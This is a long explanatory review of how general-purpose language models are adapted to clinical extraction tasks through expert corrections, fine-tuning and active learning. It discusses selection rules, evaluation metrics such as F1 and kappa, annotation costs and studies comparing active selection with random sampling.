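# Adapting general-purpose language models to clinical tasks with expert corrections and active learning

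## How expert corrections can adapt a general language model

A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that developers train on huge quantities of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Such a model can answer questions about a medical record without special preparation, but its answers on a particular clinical task are often worse than a trained person's. One remedy is to have clinicians correct some answers and then train the model further on the corrected versions. Because clinicians have little time for this, some teams add active learning. In each round, they use a selection rule to score every unlabelled case and choose which cases the expert labels next.

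Adaptation starts with the base model, which is the general-purpose model before anyone trains it on the clinical task. Prompting does not change its weights. The user writes an instruction followed by the record, and improves the results by improving the instruction. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes its weights or adds a small number of new ones.

Expert corrections can be used to revise a model's prompt or to train its weights. Hein, Christie and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative refinement and goal articulation to optimize large language models*, revised the prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They compared the model's output for 152 kidney tumour reports with a hand-checked answer key, traced the cause of each discrepancy and rewrote the instructions, over six rounds. By the last round the model made 14 major errors in 1,413 extracted items, but these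 were counted on the same reports that had guided the rewriting. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, instead used human labels to fine-tune Llama-3.1 8B, an openly available model with eight billion weights. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. On breast pathology reports, the share with every requested field correct rose from 42.9% to 91.5%.

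### Why clinical text is hard

Clinicians write for colleagues who share their shorthand, such as ER for estrogen receptor and FISH for fluorescence in situ hybridization, a laboratory test (*Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports*, 2025). *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)* (2026) lists nonstandard abbreviations, complex syntax and frequent grammatical errors as further obstacles to processing clinical text. A simple search for "carcinoma" also returns reports that are "negative for carcinoma", as *Applications of Large Language Models in Pathology* (2024) points out. The pathologist on Hein and colleagues' team had to explain that "consistent with" often expresses more certainty in a pathology report than in everyday English.

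Other difficulties come from a study's own rules rather than from the text. Oncocytoma is a kidney tumour that rarely behaves like a cancer. Hein and colleagues grouped it with benign growths and growths of uncertain behaviour, but the kidney prompt of Liu and colleagues lists it among the possible cancers. Even a model with perfect textbook knowledge would misclassify oncocytoma in one of these studies unless someone told it which rule to follow. Expert corrections convey this kind of rule well.

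A random sample of reports may contain no examples of a rare finding. Of the 2,297 kidney reports that Hein and colleagues used to validate their pipeline, only eight recorded the subtype TFE3-rearranged carcinoma. A team that labels a hundred reports at random from such a collection will probably see none of these cases.

Privacy rules limit which data and models can be used. In *Information extraction from German radiological reports*, Jantscher, Gunzer and colleagues (2023) blame legal restrictions for the small number of German clinical datasets, and hospitals often need a formal agreement before they can send records to a commercial model. Liu and colleagues therefore used only models that run on a single desktop-grade graphics card inside the institution. Labelling is also expensive because it requires people with medical training. A hematologist labelled Liu and colleagues' bone marrow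 reports, and medical students labelled the rest after training from attending physicians with 8 to 11 years of practice.

### Once round the loop

For the breast pathology reports, the model is prompted to identify which of four cancers the pathologist diagnosed in the left breast, among them ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) and invasive lobular carcinoma (ILC). It returns a 1 or a 0 for each in a fixed format, and a short script copies the answer into a table. If several thousand unlabelled reports are waiting, the selection rule scores all of them, for instance by how unsure the model is of its answer, and the expert reviews those with the highest scores. In one of these, the model might have put 0 for ILC where the pathologist described it, and the expert would change the 0 to a 1.

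A second script converts the corrected row back into the text the model should have produced, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce that text for that report. The retrained model then processes the remaining reports again, their ranking changes, and the next batch goes out for correction. The computing costs little. Each model that Liu and colleagues trained on one dataset took one to three hours on a single graphics card, at a cloud price of $0.80 to $2.40.

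After each round, the team scores the model on labelled reports kept out of training. In *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records* (2026), the team annotates more sentences if the score falls below a chosen threshold, such as 90% on the F-measure explained below. It may also revise the annotation guidelines, since a low score can result from annotators interpreting them differently.

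The task in this walk-through comes from Liu and colleagues, who did not use a selection rule. They labelled a set of reports, trained a model on it, and then retrained on random subsets to find out how few reports they needed. Between 43 and 100 training reports per dataset were enough to match a second human annotator, and in three of the four datasets that was roughly the smallest subset they tried. When a task needs so few examples, active learning can save at most a hundred reports. It is more useful when the important findings are rare or the task needs far more examples.

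Corrections can also apply to the rules that produce the labels. In *Multi-Task LLM with LoRA Fine-Tuning for Automated Cancer Staging and Biomarker Extraction* (2026), the researchers wrote text-matching patterns to label cancer reports, audited 7,481 reports by hand, and revised the patterns under clinical guidance until the errors levelled off. They then fine-tuned a model on the resulting labels. Repairing one pattern efficiently fixes the labels for every report it matches, but a mistake that the audit misses also affects every report matched by that pattern.

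A clinician's correction does not by itself adapt a model. Yuan, Kang and colleagues, in *Human-in-the-loop machine learning for healthcare* (2024), distinguish clinicians who verify or correct labels during data preparation from doctors who double-check a finished model's suggestions. Most everyday correction is of the second kind. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* (2026) cites an analysis of 200 AI-drafted visit notes in which clinicians frequently corrected factual details. Each edit repaired one note, but it would train a model only if someone kept the draft, the source and the edited version together and ran the training. Review can also be used only to measure accuracy. In *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline* (2026), which covers more than 6,000 patients, people checked the outputs to establish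 that accuracy exceeded 90%, and the model's weights did not change.

### Splitting the data and scoring the model

Liu and colleagues divided their 978 breast reports into 391 for training, 293 for development and 294 for testing. They fine-tuned the model's weights on the training set, compared prompts and settings on the development set, and kept the test set for the final score.

If a team checks its test score after every round of corrections and stops when the score is high enough, it has used the test set to make a choice, and the score will tend to overstate the model's performance. Reports used to decide whether to continue are development data, so the final score needs to come from reports that were not used in any decision. Those reports should also be drawn at random, because a rule that selects reports for correction deliberately collects unusual cases.

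Scoring requires reference labels, the answers that count as correct. The simplest score, the share of correct answers, says little about rare findings. Hein and colleagues checked whether their pipeline could detect metastatic kidney cancer, that is, cancer that had spread to distant organs. After a pathologist's review of the disagreements, the counts were:

| | Metastatic | Not metastatic |
|---|---|---|
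| Pipeline reports metastasis | 231 | 14 |
| Pipeline reports none | 2 | 2,050 |

Precision is the share of the pipeline's positive findings that are correct, here 231 of 245, or 0.94. Recall is the share of true cases that it finds, here 231 of 233, or 0.99. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.97 here, and it drops sharply if either precision or recall is low. A program that always answered "not metastatic" would be right on 90% of these reports but have a recall of zero. For several categories, researchers often report macro-averaged F1, the plain mean of the F1 for each category, so that a subtype with eight reports counts as much as one with 1,700.

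Exact-match accuracy is stricter. It is the share of reports in which every requested field is correct. Suppose a model fills in four fields for each of ten reports and makes two mistakes in 40 fields. Its field-level accuracy is 95%. If the mistakes fall in different reports, exact-match accuracy is 80%; if both fall in one report, it is 90%. The gap can be wide in practice. The two people who labelled the breast test set for Liu and colleagues agreed on 97.3% of fields, yet the second matched the first on every field in only 75.5% of reports. (The exact-match figures of Hein and colleagues count single items, so the two studies' numbers are not comparable.)

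Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. It is calculated as κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator gave the same proportions of yes and no answers but at random. Suppose two annotators read 100 reports for a rare condition. Both say yes to 4, both say no to 88, and each says yes alone to another 4. They agree on 92% of reports. But each said yes 8% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.08² + 0.92², or about 85%, and kappa is only 0.46. Something similar appears in the data of Liu and colleagues. Annotators agreed on 92.4% of fields for bone marrow reports and 93.3% for prostate scans, but average kappa was 0.54 for bone marrow and 0.88 for prostate. One of the two bone marrow questions concerned a condition found in 7% of reports.

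### Where the method came from

The loop predates today's language models by decades. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) wanted to sort news stories into rare categories. They saw that random sampling would waste the labeller's time, because if one text in a thousand belongs to a category, 500 random texts will usually contain no example of it. Their program labelled every text provisionally, asked a person about the few it was least certain of, retrained, and repeated for as long as the person was willing. On newswire titles, this cut the number of labels needed for a given quality by as much as 500-fold. They also noted that without a reasonable first classifier, the program may search more or less at random for a long time before it finds a member of a rare class.

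*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the general form, pool-based active learning, in which an algorithm starts with a small labelled set and chooses which cases to have labelled from a large unlabelled pool. In a toy example with 400 points in two overlapping clouds, a classifier reached an accuracy of 0.9 when trained on 30 points chosen this way, compared with 0.7 when trained on 30 random points. The gain was smaller on a real task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, where accuracy after 30 labels was 0.81 with active learning and 0.73 with random selection.

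Biomedical researchers applied the idea to named entity recognition, which marks terms such as diseases or drugs in text. *Accelerating the annotation of sparse named entities by dynamic sentence selection* (2008) used it for rare entities, for which existing annotated collections seldom suited a new project. In *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition*, Chen, Lask and colleagues (2017) built the whole loop into working software and tested it with two nurses. The program retrained in the background so the nurses never had to wait for the next sentence. The selection rule beat random choice in simulations with ready-made labels, but not always when nurses did the annotation and their time was measured. The sentences it chose carried more information but took longer to annotate.

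Large language models removed the weak point that Lewis and Gale had found, the first classifier, because a base model with a prompt can now fill that role. Without any training, Llama-3.1 8B got every field right in 55.8% of reports on average across the four datasets of Liu and colleagues, and GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer ones have long surpassed, did so in 86.1%. The expert can start from a draft answer, and far fewer examples may be enough. An earlier statistical tool for breast pathology needed more than 6,000 annotated reports to reach 90% exact match. The same progress raises doubts about whether to train at all. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (2025), researchers developed a working extraction prompt for breast cancer records in two days by reviewing errors together with the model. Some new clinical projects still use active learning. *A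 Dataset and Resources for Identifying Patient Health Literacy Information* (2026) used a language model to pick 200 notes that would make its collection more varied.

It is harder to say how common the practice is outside publications. The best evidence is *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people who work on language processing in general, not in medicine. Of the 144 people who completed it in the winter of 2024–25, 63 (44%) had used active learning. A similar survey in 2009 found 20%, but the comparison is loose. The newer figure is also probably too high for the field as a whole, because the organisers wrote to 601 people who had published on active learning.

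Those who had used other methods instead of active learning gave mostly practical reasons. Almost half (49%) said they lacked the expertise, 37% expected setup to take too much work, and 32% knew of no suitable annotation tool. A quarter had never heard of active learning, and only 14% doubted that it works. That doubt has some basis, since Romberg and colleagues stress that nobody can reliably estimate the savings in advance and that an unlucky combination of model and selection rule can do worse than choosing examples at random.

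Respondents also described 33 projects with human annotators from 2020 onwards. They considered 91% of these projects successful but thought active learning was effective in 67%. Projects most often stopped because the budget ran out (39%), while 30% stopped based on a score on held-out data. Only two of the 33 projects used a model with a billion or more weights. Practitioners' favorable view of active learning therefore comes almost entirely from experience with smaller models such as BERT, which can do little on a new task until someone trains them for it.

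## Choosing which cases the expert sees

Most selection rules rank unlabelled reports by the model's uncertainty. Others choose reports that together cover the collection well, or reports on which two models give different answers. Every rule takes more effort than picking reports at random, and in recent tests on large language models the extra effort has often brought no benefit. The search for rare findings is the most promising exception.

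### Scoring uncertainty

Suppose a model reads follow-up scan reports and classifies each tumour as grown, stable or shrunken. It assigns a probability to each label. Call the highest probability p₁ and the next highest p₂. Three scores are in common use:

- Least confidence is 1 − p₁. The expert sees the highest scores first.
- Margin is p₁ − p₂. The expert sees the smallest margins first.
- Entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, summed over all the labels. The expert sees the highest values first. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

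| Report | Label probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

For report B, the entropy is −(0.50 ln 0.50 + 0.45 ln 0.45 + 0.05 ln 0.05), or 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.15 = 0.86. Report A comes last under all three scores, but the scores differ on which report comes first. Margin puts B first because the model gives two labels almost equal probability, and the expert's answer will show where the boundary between them lies. Entropy and least confidence put C first because the model spreads its probability almost evenly across the three labels, which brings the entropy close to its maximum (ln 3, or 1.10). There may be a lot to learn from C, or the report may only be missing a description of how the tumour changed.

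With two labels, all three scores rank reports in the same order, by how close the probability is to 0.5. Many extraction tasks are a series of yes-or-no questions, so the choice of score often does not matter. A more important problem is that if the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, none of the three scores will select that report for the expert.

### When the answer is free text

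Uncertainty is harder to measure when the model writes a summary or fills in a form. A language model produces text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, with a probability for each token. The probability of the whole answer is the product:

conf(x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Here x is the record and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the answer. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues, 2025) uses this product as its measure of confidence. The product shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token answer scores 0.36 and a 100-token answer scores 0.006, so the expert would mostly see long answers. Taking the m-th root removes the effect of length, and both answers then score 0.95.

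Averaging over tokens causes a different problem in form-filling, where it can hide uncertainty about a diagnosis. In an output of 40 tokens, 39 might be field names and punctuation with probabilities close to 1, while the last is the 1 or 0 that records a diagnosis, with a probability of 0.5. The average token probability is about 0.99, so the report looks safe. For a task like the breast pathology extraction described earlier, it makes more sense to apply the ordinary formulas to the probability of each 1 or 0.

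Some commercial services do not return token probabilities. A team can then give the model the same record several times, with some randomness in the output, and measure how much the answers vary. Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) included a score of this kind in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*. They generated several outputs while switching off random parts of the network (dropout) and treated low word overlap between them as a sign of uncertainty. Word overlap is a crude guide in medicine, where "nodes negative" and "no lymph node involvement" mean the same thing.

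BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) also uses repeated runs, and tries to distinguish ambiguous cases from cases where the model still has something to learn. It takes the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose the model answers "metastatic" with a probability of 0.5 on every run. Both terms are 0.69 nats, so the BALD score is zero. The report may be ambiguous, and one more label would teach the model little. If instead half the runs give 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the averaged prediction is still 0.5, but each individual prediction is nearly certain, so the score is 0.693 − 0.056, or about 0.64. The runs contradict each other, which suggests that the model has not yet learned a rule that a label could teach it.

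### Coverage and disagreement

Uncertainty scores rank each report separately, so the highest-ranked reports can be near-copies of each other. *Multilingual Hope Speech Detection* (2025), which concerns hopeful messages online, added the 20 texts with the highest entropy in every round. If a hospital did this and the model was most uncertain about reports that used one clinic's template, all 20 reports could use that template, and the expert would make the same correction 20 times.

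Coverage rules avoid this by choosing the batch as a set. They start from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes for each text so that similar texts get similar lists. One such rule, k-center, chooses k reports so that no report in the collection is far from a chosen one. If zᵢ is the embedding of report i, the rule looks for the set S of k reports that minimises

maxᵢ minⱼ∈S ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖

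This formula depends only on the report farthest from the selected ones, so it often selects isolated outliers, as Arabelly and colleagues point out. In a hospital archive, those might be misfiled letters or pages of scanning errors. Facility location instead maximises a sum over all reports, Σᵢ maxⱼ∈S K(zᵢ, zⱼ), where K measures similarity, so a single odd document has little influence. A simpler approach is to cluster the embeddings and draw one report from each cluster.

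Selection can also combine coverage with uncertainty. Arabelly and colleagues worked with general instruction collections already sorted into named tasks, such as translation or summarisation. They gave each task at least five examples, or all it had if fewer. They divided the rest of the budget in inverse proportion to the base model's average confidence on each task, so a task with a confidence of 0.2 got twice as many of these additional examples as one with 0.4. The method did at least as well as the best existing ones and cut annotation costs by up to 80%. A hospital could treat note types or departments as tasks, but this approach has yet to be tested on clinical notes.

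Under a disagreement rule, two models process the same unlabelled reports, and the expert reviews those on which their answers differ. If a report has only one correct answer, at least one model must be wrong about it, so the expert's time is unlikely to be wasted. The rule misses reports on which both models make the same mistake, and models trained on similar text could well share many mistakes.

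### Clinical projects that chose their cases

The most conventional clinical use comes from cardiology. In *Pre-AF 13*, Shakhmatova, Kriukov and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict which heart patients would develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They needed to extract 73 variables from 80,576 records from a Russian cardiology centre. Hand-written rules could extract the simpler variables, such as age and diabetes. For drug names, thickening of the left ventricle and peripheral artery disease, the team trained RuBioRoBERTa, a BERT-type model for Russian biomedical text. The records were too sensitive and the labelling too specialised for crowdsourcing, so physicians did the labelling. In each round, they labelled the predictions the current model was least certain about, and the team retrained it.

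The finished extractors reached an F1 of 0.95 for drug names, 0.98 for thickening of the ventricle and 0.92 for arterial disease. The team labelled its test documents without active learning to avoid bias. The scores are good, but without a second model trained on the same number of randomly chosen reports, it is unclear how much the selection contributed. The choice of starting model did make a difference, as two general Russian models reached only 0.91 and 0.93 on drug names. The hand-written rules, which involved no active learning, averaged 0.98 on the yes-or-no variables.

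In *Interactive active learning for literature screening*, Li, Plasek and colleagues (2026) applied a disagreement rule to larger models. The task was to decide which articles belong in a biomedical literature review. From a labelled corpus of 6,331 articles, they picked those that GPT-4o had misclassified but DeepSeek had classified correctly. They fine-tuned three GPT models on these cases, adding DeepSeek's written reasoning where available. The best of the three, GPT-4o-mini, reached an F1 of 0.93 and a recall of 0.95 on a separate set of 291 articles about cancer immunotherapy and language models in medicine.

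The phrase "interactive active learning" suggests more human supervision than the method uses. The human contribution is the labels, which the corpus already had before selection began. The selection rule needs those labels to identify articles that GPT-4o got wrong and DeepSeek got right, so the method reduces the number of training examples but not the amount of labelling. It also leaves out every article that both models misclassified, although a human answer adds most in those cases. Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning, so a random sample of the same size might have produced some or all of the improvement.

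*Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (Wu, Moraffah and colleagues, 2025) describes PU-ADKA, a system that chooses each question together with the expert who will answer it. It first learns which experts can answer which questions. If a question comes from a paper that an expert wrote, the pair counts as a match. All other pairs count as unknown rather than as mismatches, because a cancer researcher may well be able to answer a question about sepsis. The system then picks pairs by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The reward is the model's improvement, multiplied by a measure of how varied the questions are and divided by the cost of the answers.

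Wu and colleagues tested most of this on simulated experts, with questions from 2024 biomedical papers that Llama2-7B, an older open model, could not answer. They also ran a smaller test with five real people, a physician and four doctoral students, at notional prices of $0.10 to $0.50 an answer. Another language model judged whether each of the fine-tuned model's answers captured the core of the reference answer:

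| How questions and experts were chosen | Answers judged adequate |
|---|---|
| Both at random | 7.5% |
| Questions by an existing selection method, experts at random | 9.2% |
| Same questions method, best-matched expert | 12.5% |
| PU-ADKA | 15.2% |

Choosing better questions added 1.7 points, and sending them to a suitable person added another 3.3, so the choice of person mattered more in this test. The model still failed on about 85% of the questions, and most hospitals would have to pay more than fifty cents for a specialist's answer.

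*A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records* agrees that active learning could in theory make the most of each annotation, but rejects it because of the burden of updating the model.

### Comparisons with random choice

Random selection needs no model and represents the collection fairly, so a selection rule is worth using only if the cases it picks improve the model more than a random sample of the same size. Few clinical studies seem to have tested this. One of the more useful is *Comparison of active learning algorithms in classifying head computed tomography reports*, in which researchers trained a Japanese clinical BERT model to sort 3,728 reports into five levels of importance. They hid the labels of 2,385 reports and revealed them 25 at a time, choosing each batch either by a selection rule or at random.

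The uncertainty rules beat random choice until the training set reached about 1,800 reports, by which point any method would have used most of the pool. They needed 15.4% to 40.5% fewer labels than random choice. Margin and a similar rule that uses the ratio of the top two probabilities did better than least confidence and entropy. The two rules that chose reports by their distance in embedding space did significantly worse than random choice.

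Results for similar small models in other fields range from large savings to almost none. *ATGen* (2025), which presents a software framework for active learning, cites 2021 studies in which active learning cut the number of labels needed for classification by a factor of three to five. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which looked at hate speech on TikTok, no rule reliably beat random selection, though entropy did best most often, by a very small margin. All these results are for the number of labels, not the expert's time, and the cases a rule selects may take longer to label.

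The results are worse for large language models. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three collections of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They used five measures of difficulty to select between 1% and 75% of the data. Random subsets were consistently competitive with these selections and often did best.

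To find out why, Pandia and colleagues sorted the full training data into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the full data (P) with its share of the chosen subset (Q). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) = Σ P ln(P/M). The divergence is zero when the shares match. If the data fall evenly into four clusters and a selection rule takes 70% of its examples from one cluster and 10% from each of the others, the divergence is about 0.11. Random subsets always had the lowest divergence. Across methods and subset sizes, accuracy fell as divergence rose, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

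Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation does not prove that poor coverage caused the poor accuracy. They also tested a rule that aims only for coverage, drawing one example from each of many clusters. This rule did about as well as random selection on the multiple-choice collections, but beat it in 11 of 15 comparisons on Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of task. Taking the hardest example from each cluster brought no further gain.

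This evidence applies only indirectly to a clinical team with unlabelled reports. Four of the five difficulty measures require a model already trained on the full labelled dataset, so the experiment tests how to trim labelled data. A team without labels could not calculate those four measures. The coverage result carries over more easily, because a team can compute embeddings for unlabelled reports.

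Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, came closer to a real labelling loop. They used online DPO, in which a model generates pairs of answers as it trains, a judge marks the better one, and training shifts the model towards it. Their rule first kept the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers that the model rated furthest apart. With the same number of judgements, the rule had no significant advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle took 20.2 times as much computing time. A hospital might accept the extra computing time if it saved specialists' time, but in these experiments the rule did not reduce the number of labels needed.

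Active selection prevented some failures. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to avoid harmful answers, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, the score stayed within half a point of its starting value. The large average drops came from a few runs that collapsed while others did not, and stronger models showed much smaller differences. The study used only AI models as judges and trained no model with more than seven billion weights.

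The translation study by Flores and colleagues helps to explain why results vary so much. With 100 training examples, active selection beat random choice in only 7 of 54 combinations of rule, model and language pair, and even that count is uncertain because each combination was run only three times. When they trained models on the same examples in different orders, the order accounted for 53% to 90% of the variation in scores, more than the choice of examples did. A team that tries a selection rule once and sees a better score may therefore be seeing the effect of a favorable order. The models also improved most when trained on sentences they could already translate fairly well, whereas uncertainty rules tend to avoid the easiest sentences.

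Findings also differ on the budget at which selection helps. *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports the greatest benefit at 150 examples, with random selection catching up as the budget grows. Flores and colleagues found almost no benefit at 100 or 500 examples. The two studies used different tasks and models, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

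Selection has worked better when a team knows what kind of examples it needs. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for choosing 10,000 training examples from a mixed pool of 5.8 million. Many did worse than random choice, and choosing the examples that were hardest for the model to predict did worst. The best method was a simple rule that picked examples resembling a few dozen to a few hundred samples of the target task. It averaged 50.5 across seven tests, compared with 41.1 for random selection balanced across sources. In *ALLabel* (2025), selection also beat random choice by between 5% and 6%, but the chosen examples went into the model's prompt and did not change its weights.

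None of these tests of large language models used clinical text. If their results carry over, selection should help little with a collection of similar reports from one department, because a random sample already covers it well. A coverage rule could help more with an archive that mixes departments and note types. A team can find out for certain only by labelling a random sample of equal size for comparison, which takes up the labelling effort that selection was meant to save.

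### Rare findings in a large pool

Selecting cases helps most when a random sample would contain few or no examples of the finding. Literature screening is one such case, because most articles are irrelevant. *Toward Automating the Selection of Articles Reporting EQ-5D Data* cites studies in which active learning spared reviewers 60% to 90% of the reading while still finding 95% of the relevant articles, with wide variation between topics.

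A team needs some examples before it can search for rare cases, and how it finds those examples can bias all the later work. *A Dataset and Resources for Identifying Patient Health Literacy Information* started with 300 random notes by social workers, which the team expected to contain many relevant remarks. The team then searched for keywords drawn partly from those notes. Such a search finds more of what the team already knows how to describe, so the team also added the 200 more varied notes mentioned earlier.

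Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether active learning can correct a biased starting set. They searched for a category that made up about 1% of the texts. Each search began with 50 examples of the category and 50 other texts, then added 1,000 labels over ten rounds. In one version, all 50 examples came from a single part of the category. They ran every combination of settings 25 times with DistilRoBERTa, a small relative of BERT.

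On news stories, the bias hardly mattered. The category combined world news and sport, and the starting examples included no sport. Least-confidence selection still found 90% of the sports stories and reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for random selection.

Hate speech against religious groups was a harder category to learn. All the starting examples were about Muslims, and Silcock and Löwe measured how much hate speech against other religions the final classifier could find:

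| Selection rule | Found, other religions | Found, Muslims | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 49% | 0.13 |
| Least confidence | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Discriminative active learning | 55% | 53% | 0.16 |

Least confidence did far worse than chance. The first classifier had been trained on only one kind of hate speech and confidently classified the other kinds as not hate speech, so least confidence, which selects the texts the classifier is least certain about, missed them. Discriminative active learning instead trains a second classifier to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones, then selects the texts that least resemble the labelled ones. Of the 101 examples of hate speech it selected, 94 were about religions missing from the starting set. On the news stories, however, it found fewer examples than least confidence did and ended with a lower F1, 0.63. On hate speech, even its results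 were poor, since more than four in five of the texts that each final classifier flagged were false alarms.

A search for metastatic disease that starts from reports containing the word "metastasis" could miss those that describe "deposits" or "secondaries" instead. Missing them might barely change the overall F1, because they are a small part of the total.

A prompted base model can serve as the first classifier and supply the starting examples too. Suppose 500 of 50,000 reports contain the finding, and the model flags 1,500 reports, 450 of them correctly. An expert who reviews 1,000 flagged reports will see about 300 true cases, compared with ten in a random sample of the same size. This gain would be much larger than any in the comparisons above, and it requires no uncertainty score. The 50 cases the model missed are among the 48,500 unflagged reports, about one in every 970, so random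 checks will almost never find them. If the missed cases share a feature, such as an unusual phrase or a single clinic's template, a rule that selects unfamiliar reports has a better chance of finding them.

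## What the expert's correction costs and how far it can be trusted

Researchers usually compare selection rules by the number of labels they need, but a hospital pays for specialists' time, and a correction can take two minutes or most of an hour, depending on what the expert has to supply. Experts also make mistakes, accept wrong suggestions and disagree with one another, and fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce whatever they wrote.

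### Forms of correction and their cost

The quickest correction is a label, where the expert changes a 0 to a 1 or picks an option from a list. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* estimates that people took three hours to label which findings were ruled out in 100 radiology reports, or just under two minutes per report, and assumes that they could become twice as fast with practice.

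A label costs far more when the expert has to reach a clinical decision before giving it. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), 13 oncologists annotated 121 patient notes with the matching path through an American cancer treatment guideline. The notes averaged about 55,000 characters and took an average of 46.5 minutes each to annotate, so one label cost about $390 at the quoted rate of $500 an hour.

Annotators who mark the span of text containing an answer lose time deciding where a term begins and ends, for instance whether to include "severe" in "severe inflammation". In *Is Boundary Annotation Necessary?*, Andrade, Yada and Aramaki (2024) had four annotators mark diseases and symptoms in Japanese case reports with exact boundaries, with approximate ones, or with a single click. The looser methods saved up to 25% of the time and raised agreement by up to 10%, but models trained on those annotations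 were somewhat less accurate. The annotators did the exact marking last, when practice should have made them faster, so the time saving is probably real. A team training a language model only to fill in a table can often skip this work, because the model does not need exact boundaries.

Rewriting a summary or a letter takes several minutes even when the expert starts from a draft. Ranking requires no writing, but the expert has to read two outputs to pick the better one, and the choice does not correct an error that both contain. The expert can add a written reason to any of these forms, which takes more time but lets a second reader check whether the record supports the label.

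Experts also spend time on preparation. In the projects described in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), clinical researchers did not know how the hospital's database categorised notes, so they and the engineers spent hours working out which ones to retrieve for the language model.

### Fewer sentences in the same two hours

In the 2017 study by Chen and colleagues, two nurses marked medical problems, treatments and tests in clinical notes. Each spent two hours on random sentences and, a week later, two hours on sentences picked by a rule. The rule grouped similar sentences, ranked the groups by average uncertainty, and took the most uncertain sentence from each of the top groups.

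| | Nurse 1, random | Nurse 1, selected | Nurse 2, random | Nurse 2, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences annotated | 655 | 232 | 651 | 240 |
| Words per sentence | 12 | 27 | 11 | 27 |
| Terms marked | 945 | 926 | 882 | 948 |
| F1 of the final model | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.691 |

Each nurse marked about 900 terms in two hours, with or without active learning. With active learning, they annotated almost two-thirds fewer sentences, but those sentences were more than twice as long and contained nearly three times as many terms. The nurses also worked through them more slowly, at 53 to 54 words a minute compared with 62 to 68. The resulting model was slightly worse for one nurse and slightly better for the other.

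With only two nurses, the study cannot show which method is better on average. Both nurses also annotated the random sentences first, so practice may have favored the selected ones. In simulation, the selection rule had scored higher than random selection (an F1 of 0.713 compared with 0.696), but the simulation assumed that every word takes equally long to annotate, which was not true for the nurses. The study used an older statistical model, but the lesson about people's time applies equally to language models.

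Chen and colleagues proposed using their timing data to predict how long each sentence would take to annotate, and including that prediction in the selection rule. A simple version would divide a sentence's expected benefit by its expected time. In their study, a selected sentence took about 31 seconds and a random one about 11, so a selected sentence had to improve the model nearly three times as much to be worth choosing. *Beyond uncertainty in modern active learning for trustworthy AI*, a review, argues that researchers need to check such estimates against annotators' actual behavior, including fatigue and time spent settling disagreements.

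Andrade and colleagues cite an experiment in which active learning saved up to 5.6 of 16 hours of annotation, but a team cannot infer such a saving from the number of examples alone.

### Starting from a draft

Pre-annotation reduces the work per case by giving the expert a suggested answer to accept or correct. *Markup* (Dobbie, Strafford and colleagues, 2021) tested a tool that suggests annotations and learns from the user's response. The paper describes this as active learning, although the tool does not choose which documents the user sees. Four annotators marked prescriptions in two sets of 25 clinic letters, one set by hand and the other with suggestions.

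Dobbie and colleagues report a time saving of 14.2%, but their timings of about 48 minutes per set by hand and 37 with suggestions give a saving of 23%. Agreement between annotators fell slightly, by 0.02 on the F-measure. In a separate check by one annotator, feedback cut wrong suggestions from 106 to 50 but barely changed the number of correct ones (66 to 68), so the tool had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

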